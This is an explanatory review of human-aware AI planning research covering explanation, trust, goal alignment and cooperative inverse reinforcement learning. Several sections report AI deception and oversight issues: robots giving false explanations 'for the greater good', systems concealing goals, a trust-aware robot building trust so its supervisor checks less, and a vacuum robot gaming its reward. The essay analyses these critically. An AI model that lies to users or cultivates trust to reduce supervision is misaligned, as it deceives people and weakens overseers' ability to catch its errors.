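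The first study gives some support for the contrastive part, since participants argued against specific alternatives without being asked to. But their arguments were narrower than the algorithm's, which rule out every possible route. People usually have one or two other routes in mind, and ruling out only those could take fewer facts.

The support for selectivity is weaker. Participants who could say as much as they liked weren't selective at all, and even when people do select, they may not choose the smallest number of facts. The survey cites a 2019 study by Zahra Zahedi and others, which found that users value some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent. The theory treats the two lasting explanations for the Fetch as equivalent, for example, but a user who has to steer the robot would presumably prefer the one that mentions the tucked hand. The robot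 could break such ties by choosing explanations according to the type of information a person prefers, which Zahedi and colleagues mention, but it would then also need a model of the person's preferences.

### False explanations

If corrections don't have to be true in the robot's own model, the search for a minimal explanation can return false statements that make the plan look optimal. Because all the true explanations are still available, the shortest explanation can't get longer and may well get shorter, so a robot that tries to say as little as possible would sometimes do better by lying.

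Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, give an example from the rescue scenario. A robot takes a winding route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. To explain this truthfully, it has to mention every blockage. It could instead say that one door is blocked, which is false but would make the route look sensible.

They asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether this and two other ways of misleading a teammate would be acceptable. One group judged cases where a person misled another person, the second judged cases where a robot misled a person, and the third judged cases where a person misled a robot.

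| Situation | How the teammate is misled | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing up the search | a false report that an area is clear sends them elsewhere | split into two camps, with little difference between groups |
| Explaining a route | a false report about one door replaces a longer true explanation | more approval, reaching about 60% when the listener was a robot |
| Getting through a locked door | blocking another path forces them to open the door | mixed between people, more approval when a robot did it, and about 60% when a robot was misled |

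Across all the questions, participants tended to be clearly for or clearly against misleading the teammate. When the teammate was human, approval was almost the same overall whether a person or a robot misled them. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when the teammate was a robot. Approval of the false explanation disappeared once participants learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot.

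Chakraborti and Kambhampati seem to overstate their result when they conclude that the public is positive, at least in the abstract, about lying for the greater good if the lie would go undetected. Participants were asked whether the lie was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance" or served its purpose better, so they didn't have to consider that it might backfire. Much of the extra approval came from people's willingness to mislead a machine, which is little evidence of whether they would accept a machine misleading them.

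Another question was about an explanation that was true but had played no part in the planning, namely that two parts of the building do not connect on the upper part of the map. Only 15 per cent of those who imagined a human teammate objected to it. Being true about the world is therefore a separate requirement from reflecting the robot's reasoning, and people may care much less about the second.

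Medicine offers the closest human parallel. The Hippocratic writings advise doctors to conceal most things from patients, and a placebo can help a patient who believes in it. But support for deceiving patients has fallen considerably, and placebos work less well if people learn that doctors routinely lie. Deception also undermines consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon lost because he had not mentioned a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also note that when doctors do deceive patients, the aim is to make the patient independent of the doctor again, and that relationships with machines generally have no such aim.

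They argue that the problem goes beyond value alignment. A robot could share its team's goal exactly and still lie to help achieve it. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. Many systems also work for someone other than the person they are talking to. The scenarios in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) include an AI sales agent that represents an online shop while it advises a customer on buying a laptop. A lie told by such an agent may not even be for the listener's own good.

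A system that models what observers believe can also plan actions that conceal its goals, either to protect privacy or to deceive. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people are less careful when they don't realize a system is modelling them, and they point to how social media platforms profile their users. They say that human-aware systems should have an overarching goal of benefiting people. The rule that explanations must be true is easier to check, but a robot can still mislead someone by choosing which truths to tell.

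### Trust as an expectation of success

Researchers who build trust into AI systems have usually treated it as a judgement of reliability. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, define it through the person's beliefs about the robot instead. In their account, the person is unsure which model the robot is using and gives each possible model M a probability P(M). The person also has a standard for the task, which Zahedi and colleagues call a contract, based on their idea of how someone should ideally do it. The probability that the robot will meet this standard, according to the person, is

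p = Σ P(success | M) · P(M)

where the sum covers all the models the person considers possible. Trust increases with p. It is appropriate if p equals the robot's actual probability of success. If p is higher, the person trusts the robot too much, and if it is lower, too little.

The person accepts the robot's decision if

p · U⁺ + (1 − p) · U⁻ > −c

where U⁺ is the value of success, U⁻ is the (negative) value of failure and c is the cost of turning the decision down.

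Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a robot can lift heavy boxes. The user expects it to succeed nine times out of ten if it can, and one time in ten if it can't. The user's estimate of the chance of success is then p = 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58. If success is worth 10, failure −20 and refusal −1, accepting has an expected value of −2.6, so the user refuses. If the robot can in fact lift heavy boxes, its chance of success is 0.9 and the user is wrong to refuse. Telling the user that it can would raise p to 0.9 and the expected value of accepting to 7.

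This definition gives a system a target other than maximizing trust. But it compares only two probabilities, so a false explanation could satisfy it. If the robot persuaded the user with an invented story about its motors, p could still end up at the right value, and the user would have appropriate trust for a bad reason. The story might then lead them to misjudge the robot on the next task.

Zahedi and colleagues also use the model to distinguish three kinds of information that affect trust, following work by John Lee and Katrina See. Performance is what the robot can do, process is how closely its way of working matches the person's ideal, and purpose is whether it pursues the person's goal. They tested this with 123 people, who played employees advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Participants read about a task, answered 15 questions about trust, watched one of six videos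 of the robot and then answered similar questions.

| Kind of information | What the robot did | Predicted change in trust | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | lifted a heavy block | up | up |
| Performance | failed to lift it | down | down |
| Process | picked up the block that was easy to reach | up | up |
| Process | moved other blocks to reach one underneath | down | up |
| Purpose | helped the participant's friend win a contest | up | up |
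| Purpose | helped the friend's rival | down | down, but not significantly |

The fourth result is awkward for human-aware AI. Participants knew the robot was supposed to do the task in the easiest way, yet their trust rose after they watched it do needless work, the kind of behaviour explicable planning tries to avoid. Zahedi and colleagues explain that participants had also learned that the robot could do the job, which seems to have mattered more. Ratings of performance rose considerably, while ratings of process hardly changed. An odd plan may therefore do little damage to trust if it works, but it could matter more when the person pays for the extra effort or has to decide whether to stop the robot halfway through.

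The weak result for purpose may be due to the questionnaire. The purpose questions measure people's faith that the robot will complete its task, not whose interests they think it serves. A robot that competently helps a rival could score well on them. The analysis may also have missed real changes. The paper describes its tests as repeated-measures tests, but the reported degrees of freedom fit a usually less sensitive test that treats the answers before and after the video as coming from different people.

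### Trust over repeated tasks

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan, Mudit Verma and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a robot that performs a series of tasks under a human supervisor. As trust grows, the supervisor watches less often and is slower to stop a plan that looks strange. For each task, the robot chooses between the plan the supervisor expects, its own most efficient plan and a compromise. Behaving as expected is usually less efficient, but it builds trust that lets the robot use more efficient plans later. The robot uses an MDP whose states are levels of trust to weigh lost efficiency on the current task against gains on future ones.

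Suppose the plan a supervisor expects has a cost of 16 and the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 6. If the supervisor sees the robot following the lowest-cost plan, they will stop it, which adds a cost of 20. For a single task, the lowest-cost plan is better on average when the chance that the supervisor is watching is below half. A robot that also considers future tasks may follow the expected plan for a while to bring that chance below half.

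This could save a competent team a lot of unnecessary effort. It also gives the robot a reason to build trust so that people watch it less, whether or not that trust is warranted. The method assumes the robot's own model of the task is correct. If the model is wrong, the robot may make its most serious mistakes when the supervisor has stopped checking.

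## How did a framework for explanation become an account of value alignment?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the user gave the robot the right goal. If the robot's plan would seem odd to the user, the robot can explain it or choose a more familiar one. But odd behaviour can also be a sign that the instruction left out something the user cares about. If a robot makes bad tea because it used the cheap tea bags, explaining why it chose them doesn't improve the tea.

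In his 2023 conference abstract, Sreedharan listed methods of explanation as work already done and value alignment as a problem he planned to attempt with the same framework. That December, in the *AI Magazine* article with the tea example, he argued that the two problems are inverses of each other.

### One mismatch, two remedies

Explanation and value alignment both begin with a gap between what the user expected and what the robot did. In explanation, the robot keeps its plan and corrects the user's beliefs until the user expects that plan. In value alignment, the robot works out what the user expected to get from the instruction and changes its plan to deliver it.

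Sreedharan uses the tea example again to show the second case. The good tea bags are on a shelf next to the robot and the cheap ones are in the next room. The user doesn't think to say which to use, because they assume the robot will take the nearest. But the robot can't reach the shelf without help, so it fetches the cheap ones. If it knew what the user believed about its reach, it could infer that they expected the good tea and check this with them first.

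For explaining a plan, the user's false belief about the shelf would only be an error to correct, but for alignment it also helps show what the user wants, because it accounts for what they left unsaid. *Goal Alignment* describes its aim as inverting the earlier work in this way.

Explicable planning also changes the robot's plan to suit the user, so it is easy to mistake for alignment.

| Problem | What is fixed | What changes | What must match |
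|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | the robot's plan | the user's beliefs, and with them their expectations | the plan the user expects and the robot's plan |
| Explicable planning | the stated goal, taken as complete, and the user's expectations | the robot's plan | the robot's behaviour and the behaviour the user expects |
| Value alignment | the outcome the user intended | the robot's reading of the goal, and with it the plan | the actual outcome and the intended one |

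Suppose the user thinks the good tea is in the blue tin, but someone has moved it to the red one. If the stated goal is only "make tea", an explicable planner chooses the blue tin because the user expects it to, and makes the wrong tea. An aligned robot uses the red tin, which produces the right tea even though it looks like a mistake to the user. *Goal Alignment* allows the robot's behaviour to look nothing like what the user had in mind, as long as the outcome satisfies them.

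The inversion is less exact than it looks in the table. When the robot explains a plan, it can test any correction to M^H by planning in the corrected model, because it knows which plan the user must end up expecting. In alignment, the robot has to match the user's intention, which it can't observe. Many intentions could have produced the same instruction, so the robot has to guess or ask. The user has the last word on what they want, but the robot still relies on M^R to work out what is possible, so authority does not pass entirely to the user. If M^R is wrong about the shelf, the robot will fetch the cheap tea unnecessarily.

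### How an instruction goes wrong

On this account, a user starts with a desired outcome, imagines what the robot would do in response to different instructions, and picks one that seems to lead to that outcome. The user, who was mostly a spectator in the work on explanation, is now a supervisor. Tulli and colleagues argue that a supervisor's most important model is their model of the system, since they can't give useful guidance without knowing what the system knows. Any of the three asymmetries can keep the instruction from producing the outcome the user wants.

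*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives an example of missing knowledge. A customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays with all the money in the customer's bank account, which triggers overdraft fees.

A user can also know all the relevant facts and not see what follows from them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The designer may well know that the robot can empty its bag, but didn't search as far ahead as the robot does. *Expectation Alignment* adds that people may reason as if each action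 had only one possible result, and even with that simplification may overlook some of the ways the robot could reach a state they want it to avoid.

An instruction can seem complete and still fail if the user and the robot unknowingly mean different things by the same word. For example, the robot may have learned to call expensive tea "good" when the user means fresh tea.

Sreedharan wrote in 2023 that methods for handling differences in reasoning and vocabulary were clearly lacking in alignment, and the two main papers since then have filled little of that gap. *Goal Alignment* assumes that the user and the robot share a vocabulary. The definitions in *Expectation Alignment* allow for faulty reasoning, but the paper sets aside the case where a user underestimates how clever the robot is, which seems to be what went wrong with the vacuum cleaner.

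*Goal Alignment* also claims that people's inability to model the robot correctly is central to all value alignment problems. This is too strong. The paper allows that the tea drinker may have forgotten to mention the quality of the tea, and *Expectation Alignment* excludes errors such as a bug in the code for a reward function. Someone may also give a vague instruction because they haven't made up their mind. None of these is a false belief about the robot, and a robot that looks for such a belief may not find out what went wrong.

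### Specify, propose, revise

Sreedharan joins explanation and alignment in a loop. The user states an objective based on what they currently believe. The robot infers their intent, chooses the behaviour that fits it best and proposes it, with an explanation or a description of the likely outcome. The user may then change their expectations, and perhaps the objective, and the process starts again. In the tea example, the robot could say that it can't reach the shelf and offer to use the tea bags from the next room. The user could accept, pass it the good ones or ask for coffee instead.

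Because either the robot or the user can close the gap, the robot needs a rule about which of them should change. In Sreedharan's version, the robot tries to meet the user's expectations. If it discovers an opportunity the user has overlooked, it tells them, and pursues it only if they change their expectations. This rule restrains a robot that would try to improve on its instructions without being asked, but gives less protection against one that talks users into accepting whatever is easiest.

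Researchers have built parts of the loop. The explanation step is the most developed, with several algorithms and some studies with people. For the inference step, *Goal Alignment* and *Expectation Alignment* each present a method that asks the user about particular outcomes. Both papers used simulated answers, and both methods start with M^H already specified. In 2023, Sreedharan called techniques for running the whole loop an open challenge. Three years later, Sikes and Sreedharan still describe research on misalignment caused by false beliefs about the system as limited. The work they list includes questioning users and redesigning the robot's surroundings so its behaviour fits users' expectations. As they describe it, none of this work has a user learn from an explanation and then restate the goal.

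*SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for interactive agents, contains a similar exchange. A user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent sets out its provisional reading of the request, including a preference for LaGuardia because it is close. The user answers that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, and the agent revises its criteria and asks for confirmation. This avoids the difficulty of estimating M^H, because the user spots the wrong assumption. But the user can correct only the assumptions that the agent displays. The tea robot would have to recognize that the choice of tea bag was worth mentioning, and the purpose of M^H is to predict that.

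### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Goal Alignment* credits the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with establishing the modern form of the alignment problem. They begin with inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a robot watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make their behaviour optimal. This has two flaws as a route to alignment. First, the robot may adopt the person's reward function as its own, so that after watching its owner make coffee, it wants coffee itself. Second, an efficient demonstration can leave out useful information, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

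Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) turns the problem into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a^H, the robot's action a^R and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The starting state and θ are drawn at random from a distribution P_0 that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both see the current state, choose an action and observe what the other did. Because they share this reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

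In the paper's example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Robot infers | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | a clear preference for staples | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
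| 1 of each | little preference either way | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. Making one of each instead loses 0.02 in reward but gains 4.1 through what the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that making one of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. They also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of reward parameters, and found that demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on all three measures.

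The lesson works only if the human knows what the robot can make. Suppose they wrongly believe that it can produce only one kind of item at a time. They would rather have 90 staples than 90 paperclips, so they make two staples. The robot assumes they know all its options, so it makes 90 staples and never finds out that 50 of each would have been better. *Goal Alignment* criticizes CIRL on these grounds, arguing that what people show a robot reflects their misunderstandings of it as well as their wishes.

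The CIRL game can't represent such a misunderstanding, because both players use the same set of robot actions and the same account of what those actions do. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe the human as "a full information agent". They use this to solve the game with exponentially less computation and to drop the assumption that the human is rational. In human-aware terms, they allow for gaps in the human's reasoning but not in the human's knowledge. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that both players know P_0, which lets the human calculate what the robot believes at each step.

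CIRL researchers are aware of the problem. The 2016 paper concedes that its optimal solution assumes someone could program both the human and the robot to follow a joint policy, which is clearly infeasible. Anca Dragan, one of its authors, wrote in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) that people will not know everything about robots. She proposed that robots choose actions that make people's beliefs about them more accurate, which is close to explanation by example. The human-aware papers differ in that they include the false belief in the problem's definition.

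CIRL assumes that the user understands the machine. *Goal Alignment* and *Expectation Alignment* drop this assumption but make another strong one, that the machine has an accurate model of how the user misunderstands it. Neither assumption is likely to hold when someone has just unpacked a new robot.

The two approaches also disagree about instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it is best not to give the machine a specific purpose, but to let it converge on the right one. The human-aware papers start from the purpose the user states and treat it as evidence. This seems more realistic, since most people start by telling an AI system what to do, but it requires a theory of how people choose their words.

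### Is this really about values?

In CIRL, "value" has a technical sense, the expected total of discounted rewards, as well as the moral sense that makes "value alignment" sound like a machine sharing its user's morals. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) suggests that researchers who understand value alignment as coordinating objective functions probably got the idea from the CIRL paper. Sreedharan also follows that paper's outline, and his definition concerns only what users intend.

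In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel to list six things an AI system could align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. A system aligned with intentions does what the user means it to do, but they warn that people can intend something misinformed or unethical. A system aligned with values does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it.

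The human-aware account is mostly about alignment with a user's intentions. If a burglar asks a robot to open a neighbour's window and the robot correctly infers that it should do so quietly, it is perfectly aligned with its user. *Goal Alignment* treats building moral agents as a separate problem, takes no position on which goals people give the system, and offers its method as a way to enforce values once someone else has identified them.

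The loop moves the account slightly closer to what Shen and colleagues call desires, which are what a person would want if they were rational and informed. A user who learns from the robot's proposal that the good tea belongs to a flatmate may decide they no longer want it. But the robot corrects only the false beliefs it knows about, and the user is free to take the tea anyway.

Other researchers use the term much more broadly. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) defines value alignment in terms of human values and ethical principles, recommends Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of values as a framework, and discusses groups whose members hold different principles, such as maximizing utility and maximizing fairness. The human-aware papers have no method for settling such disagreements. "Intent alignment" would describe their work more accurately. Sreedharan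 used that term in the title of a 2025 paper, although he and Sikes still call misspecified goals a cause of "value misalignment".

### Alignment in both directions

Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers, most published between 2019 and January 2024. They concluded that researchers often treat alignment as a one-way process in which the AI system adapts to people. They propose adding a second process, "aligning humans to AI", which helps people understand AI systems, criticize them, work with them and adapt to them.

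Sreedharan's loop has the same two directions on a smaller scale. The robot adapts when it infers what the user meant, and the user adapts when an explanation corrects their beliefs. The planning work adds precision by specifying what has to change on each side and when to stop, but it leaves out nearly everything that happens over a longer period or to anyone other than the user. Shen and colleagues include people who never use a system but feel its effects, and they expect human values to change as AI spreads.

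McKinlay and colleagues reach a similar view after reviewing 172 papers. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that aims to put abstract values into practice in different contexts. This process must account for the cognitive limits of both parties and for conflicting ethical and political demands from different groups. The cognitive limits correspond fairly well to Sreedharan's asymmetry in inferential ability, but his framework has no counterpart to the political demands. The review covers papers up to November 2023, so it could include little of the human-aware work on alignment. It also screened out papers that used "values" in a sense unconnected with ethics or society, which might have excluded human-aware work with everyday examples such as tea bags.

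A harder problem for the human-aware account is that the user's intention may not exist before the conversation starts. *Goal Alignment* and *Expectation Alignment* both assume that it does, and that the robot's job is to recover it. But a user who asks for tea and realizes, on reading the robot's proposal, that they would rather have coffee had no hidden goal for the robot to find. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) describes alignment as a changing relation between a model and its user, and reports a small study in which people recognized misalignment by judging matters such as relevance, authority and risk during use. Sreedharan's loop allows in principle for intentions that form during the conversation, since the user can revise the objective at every round, but the methods built so far do not.

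## How can a system find the part of a goal that the user left out?

Goal alignment deals with users who already know what they want but state only part of it. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan chose to study this in classical planning for its simplicity. In that setting, the user states a goal instead of writing a reward function. Experiments have shown that people are bad at writing reward functions, while psychologists have argued that people naturally plan in terms of goals and subgoals. If instructions still go wrong in this easier format, the format can't be the only cause.

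### The tea and the ladder

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's version of the tea example, the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user again wants good tea without saying so, but this time they suggest a plan: fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

The robot can't follow this plan, but it can use it to infer which tea the user wants. Reaching the bottom of the cupboard doesn't require a ladder, so the user probably wants the leaves at the top. If the robot can reach them another way, such as with a long gripper, it can still make the right tea.

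Let G^H be the stated goal, G\* the true goal, and T(π, M) the state that plan π leads to in model M. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the stated goal misaligned if there is a plan π for which

T(π, M^R) ⊇ G^H but T(π, M^R) ⊉ G\*

An instruction is misaligned if the robot could follow it without achieving everything the user wanted, even if only through a plan the robot wouldn't choose. For example, a robot could make tea and leave the fridge open, so "make tea" is misaligned if the user also wants the fridge shut. Almost any short instruction is misaligned by this standard, so the definition is little help in judging how likely an instruction is to go wrong.

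In the full goal alignment problem, the robot has M^R, M^H, the stated goal and the user's plan π^H. It can ask whether any particular fact is part of G\*. It has to find a plan that achieves all of G\* in M^R, if one exists, while asking as few questions as possible. The problem also assumes that

G^H ⊆ G\* ⊆ T(π^H, M^H)

The user wants everything they asked for, and their plan would achieve everything they want if the robot were as they imagine it.

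### Simulating a plan that the robot can't follow

To find out what the user might want, the robot simulates their plan in M^H, where it can climb ladders. In the resulting state, S, the tea is made, it contains water and good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. Because the user expects this plan to give them everything they want, the true goal must be in that list. If the robot can make the whole list true, it will satisfy the user without knowing which facts matter.

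Simulating the plan in M^R wouldn't help, because the plan would fail when the robot tried to climb. The same approach works if the user describes how they would make the tea themselves, but the robot then simulates the plan in the user's own task model.

Some wishes are about avoiding things, such as a broken cup. A designer can represent these by adding a fact for the opposite, "the cup is not broken". Wishes about how the robot does the task need facts that record what happened along the way, such as "the robot used the ladder". But if every fact had an opposite, S would specify the value of every fact, and the robot could match S only by reproducing exactly the state the user expected. The more side effects a designer wants to cover, the more often the robot will probably have to ask.

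Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking users "is that all?" is bound to fail. Users leave things out because of what they believe about the task, so prompting their memory doesn't help. Someone who asks for tea would never think to add that it should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. But they could easily answer "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", so the robot asks about one fact at a time. This is a plausible claim about people, but the paper doesn't test it.

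### When to ask and when to stop

The robot first checks that it can achieve the stated goal. It then looks for a plan that achieves everything in S, and if it finds one, it doesn't ask anything. Otherwise, it ranks the facts in S that the user didn't state by how useful it would be to ask about them, and starts at the top. It stops asking when

- the user says yes to a fact that the robot can't achieve,
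- the robot can't achieve all the facts the user has said yes to together with the stated goal, or
- the robot finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, all the facts the user has said yes to and all the facts it hasn't asked about.

In the first two cases, the robot reports that no plan exists. In the third, it has a plan guaranteed to satisfy the user.

Suppose the robot asks whether it matters that it uses the ladder, and the user says no. The robot stops asking because it can achieve everything else on the list. But the list also includes the ladder being next to the cupboard, so if the robot can carry the ladder, it will fetch it, stand it there and then get the leaves with its gripper. The user gets the right tea, but moving the ladder seems pointless. This happens because the algorithm minimizes questions without accounting for wasted effort.

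In the worst case, the robot asks about every fact on the list, so it always finds a plan if there is one. It drops a fact only after the user says that it doesn't matter. If it ranks the facts badly, it will ask more questions than necessary, but it won't make the wrong tea.

### Extra effort as evidence

To estimate whether the user wants a fact f, the robot considers how well f would explain the length of the user's plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan adapt a formula from goal recognition, the problem of inferring someone's goal from their actions:

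p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ e^(−β · |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|)

C(π^H) is the cost of the user's plan, and π_f is the lowest-cost plan in M^H that achieves both the stated goal and f. β represents how rational the user is. If β is 0, every fact gets the same weight. As β rises, the robot assumes more strongly that the user wouldn't suggest unnecessary steps.

For illustration, suppose each step costs 1, so the ladder plan costs 5. In M^H, the cheapest way to make any tea is to take the poor leaves and brew them, which costs 2. With β = 1, the weights are:

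| Fact | Cheapest plan in M^H for tea and this fact | Steps left unexplained | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaves are good | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The good leaves get the highest weight, but so does the use of the ladder. The formula can't distinguish what the user wants from how they expect the robot to get it, so the robot still has to ask. The water gets the lowest weight, even though the user certainly wants it. Effort is evidence only for wishes that require it, and water takes no extra effort in the user's model, so it explains none of the ladder steps.

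The formula also evaluates one fact at a time. If the user's plan also included a trip to the cellar for milk, neither the milk nor the leaves alone would explain the whole plan, so both would get low weights.

The robot then estimates the value of asking about each fact:

V_Q(f) = p · V(f ∈ G\*) + (1 − p) · V(f ∉ G\*)

Here p is the probability that the user wants f. The two V terms measure how certain the robot would be, after a yes or a no, about whether it can satisfy the user. An exact calculation could require checking every possible combination of wishes, so the robot uses an approximation. If the user wants something the robot can't achieve, the robot is certain it can't satisfy the user, so the value is 1. Otherwise, the robot multiplies the probabilities that the user wants each of the remaining facts that stand in the way.

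In the example, only the use of the ladder could keep the robot from satisfying the user. Suppose the probability that the user cares about it is 0.8. Asking about the ladder has a value of 1, because a yes means the robot can't satisfy the user and a no means it can. Asking about the leaves has a value of 0.8, because either answer would leave the robot unsure about the ladder. The robot should therefore ask about the ladder first, and one question should be enough.

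Yet when Mechergui and Sreedharan ran this example ten times, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and as many as 8. If there were eight facts to ask about, a robot that asked in random order would need 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder. They don't explain why their robot asked so many, but one possible reason is that the formula gives relative weights, not actual probabilities. If the robot used the ladder's weight of 1 as its probability, every question would have a value of 1, so all the questions would tie.

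The 2023 preprint of *Goal Alignment* assumed that if the robot can achieve several facts separately, it can achieve them all together. This fails for a robot that can hold the cup or the kettle but not both. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2024 drops this assumption and considers which facts the robot can't achieve together. Its approximation is still guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the user's wishes are independent of one another. Both versions report the same results on test problems.

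### How hard is the problem?

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that deciding whether a robot can solve a goal alignment problem with a given number of questions is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

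The proof turns ordinary planning problems, which are known to be this hard, into goal alignment problems. Any planning problem with goal G can serve as the robot model, with G as the true goal. The human mental model adds an imaginary action that achieves G immediately, and the user's plan consists of that action alone. The robot is allowed to ask about every fact. It can then satisfy the user if and only if the original planning problem has a solution, so anyone who could solve goal alignment quickly could also solve planning quickly.

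The paper presents this result as evidence of a challenging computational problem central to goal alignment, but all the difficulty in the proof comes from planning. The robot can ask about every fact, so it can find out exactly what the user wants and still be unable to tell whether a plan exists. The result therefore doesn't show that working out the user's intention is hard. It also doesn't rule out good performance on everyday tasks, since planners often solve large problems quickly despite the same worst case.

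### Twenty-five test problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five problems from each of five standard planning domains. They used the original problem as the robot model and its goal as the true goal. They deleted one random fact from that goal to create the stated goal, and randomly deleted preconditions and "delete" effects (the facts that an action makes false) from the robot's actions to create M^H. They ran each problem ten times, with a program that answered the robot's questions correctly.

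| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Facts to ask about in the rest | Average questions in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 3 to 8 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 23 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 24 and 25 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 12 each | 9.8 to 10.8 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 55 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user's plan would have produced, so it didn't need to ask anything. One of these problems had 69 facts that it might otherwise have asked about. The whole process took an average of 35 seconds for the slowest problem and less than 5 seconds for each of the 13 without questions.

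The method saved few questions in Blocksworld, so the paper suggests that it works best when there are many facts. The Logistics results don't fit this explanation well. Two of the Logistics problems had 13 facts and needed no questions, while the other three had 12 facts and needed about 10 questions each. The number of questions depended on whether the robot could achieve the whole list.

Asking about every fact in all 25 problems would take 598 questions. The algorithm asked an average of 121, which is 477 fewer, but 406 of the questions it avoided were in the 13 problems where it asked nothing. The robot hadn't ranked any facts in those problems or estimated how likely the user was to want them, so most of the benefit came from simulating the user's plan and trying to achieve everything in it.

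It is unclear whether the ranking helped, because the paper compares the algorithm only with asking about everything, not with asking in random order. If one fact stands in the way, a robot that asks in random order will need an average of 28 questions to reach it when there are 55 facts, compared with the algorithm's 29.3. With 23 facts the averages are 12 and 14.1, and with 25 facts they are 13 and 14. Among the larger problems, the algorithm did clearly better than this estimate only in the Elevators problem with 24 facts, where it asked 6.7 questions. Random order would have done worse if more than one fact stood in the way, which is possible, but the paper doesn't give the number.

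### How far the tests resemble real users

The researchers deleted only one fact from each goal, so the missing fact always accounted for the whole cost of an optimal plan. This made the test problems easier in several respects, because real users may leave out more than one thing at once and don't plan optimally.

The true goal was also always achievable, since it came from a problem the robot could solve. The user could therefore never say yes to something impossible, and the first two reasons to stop asking never applied. The tests don't show how the robot handles a user whose wish it can't fulfil, though a false belief about the robot causes the most disappointment in that case.

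The simulated users only overestimated what the robot could do, never underestimated it, because deleting preconditions and "delete" effects makes actions easier to use and less disruptive. People can also underestimate a robot, and then fail to rule out something they didn't know it could do.

The assumption that users always answer correctly is also generous. A user who has to answer 29 questions about a rover may stop reading them carefully. A mistaken yes may lead the robot to do unnecessary work or report that the task is impossible. A mistaken no is worse, because the robot can then drop something the user wanted and still treat its plan as guaranteed.

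The guarantee depends most on M^H, which the robot is assumed to know. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks that the user believes all the leaves in the cupboard are the same. When it simulates the ladder plan, "the leaves are good" won't be in the final state, so the robot will never ask about the leaves and may report success with the cheap ones. Some methods for generating explanations can handle uncertainty about the user's beliefs, but this algorithm uses a single model of the user. It also needs the user to suggest a complete plan, which is a lot of work for a request as simple as a cup of tea.

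### Wishes that seem inevitable

A later method doesn't need a plan from the user or a single known M^H. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and may be looking forward to it. They don't mention the walk because they think there is no other way to get there. The system then sends them by metro, and they miss the walk.

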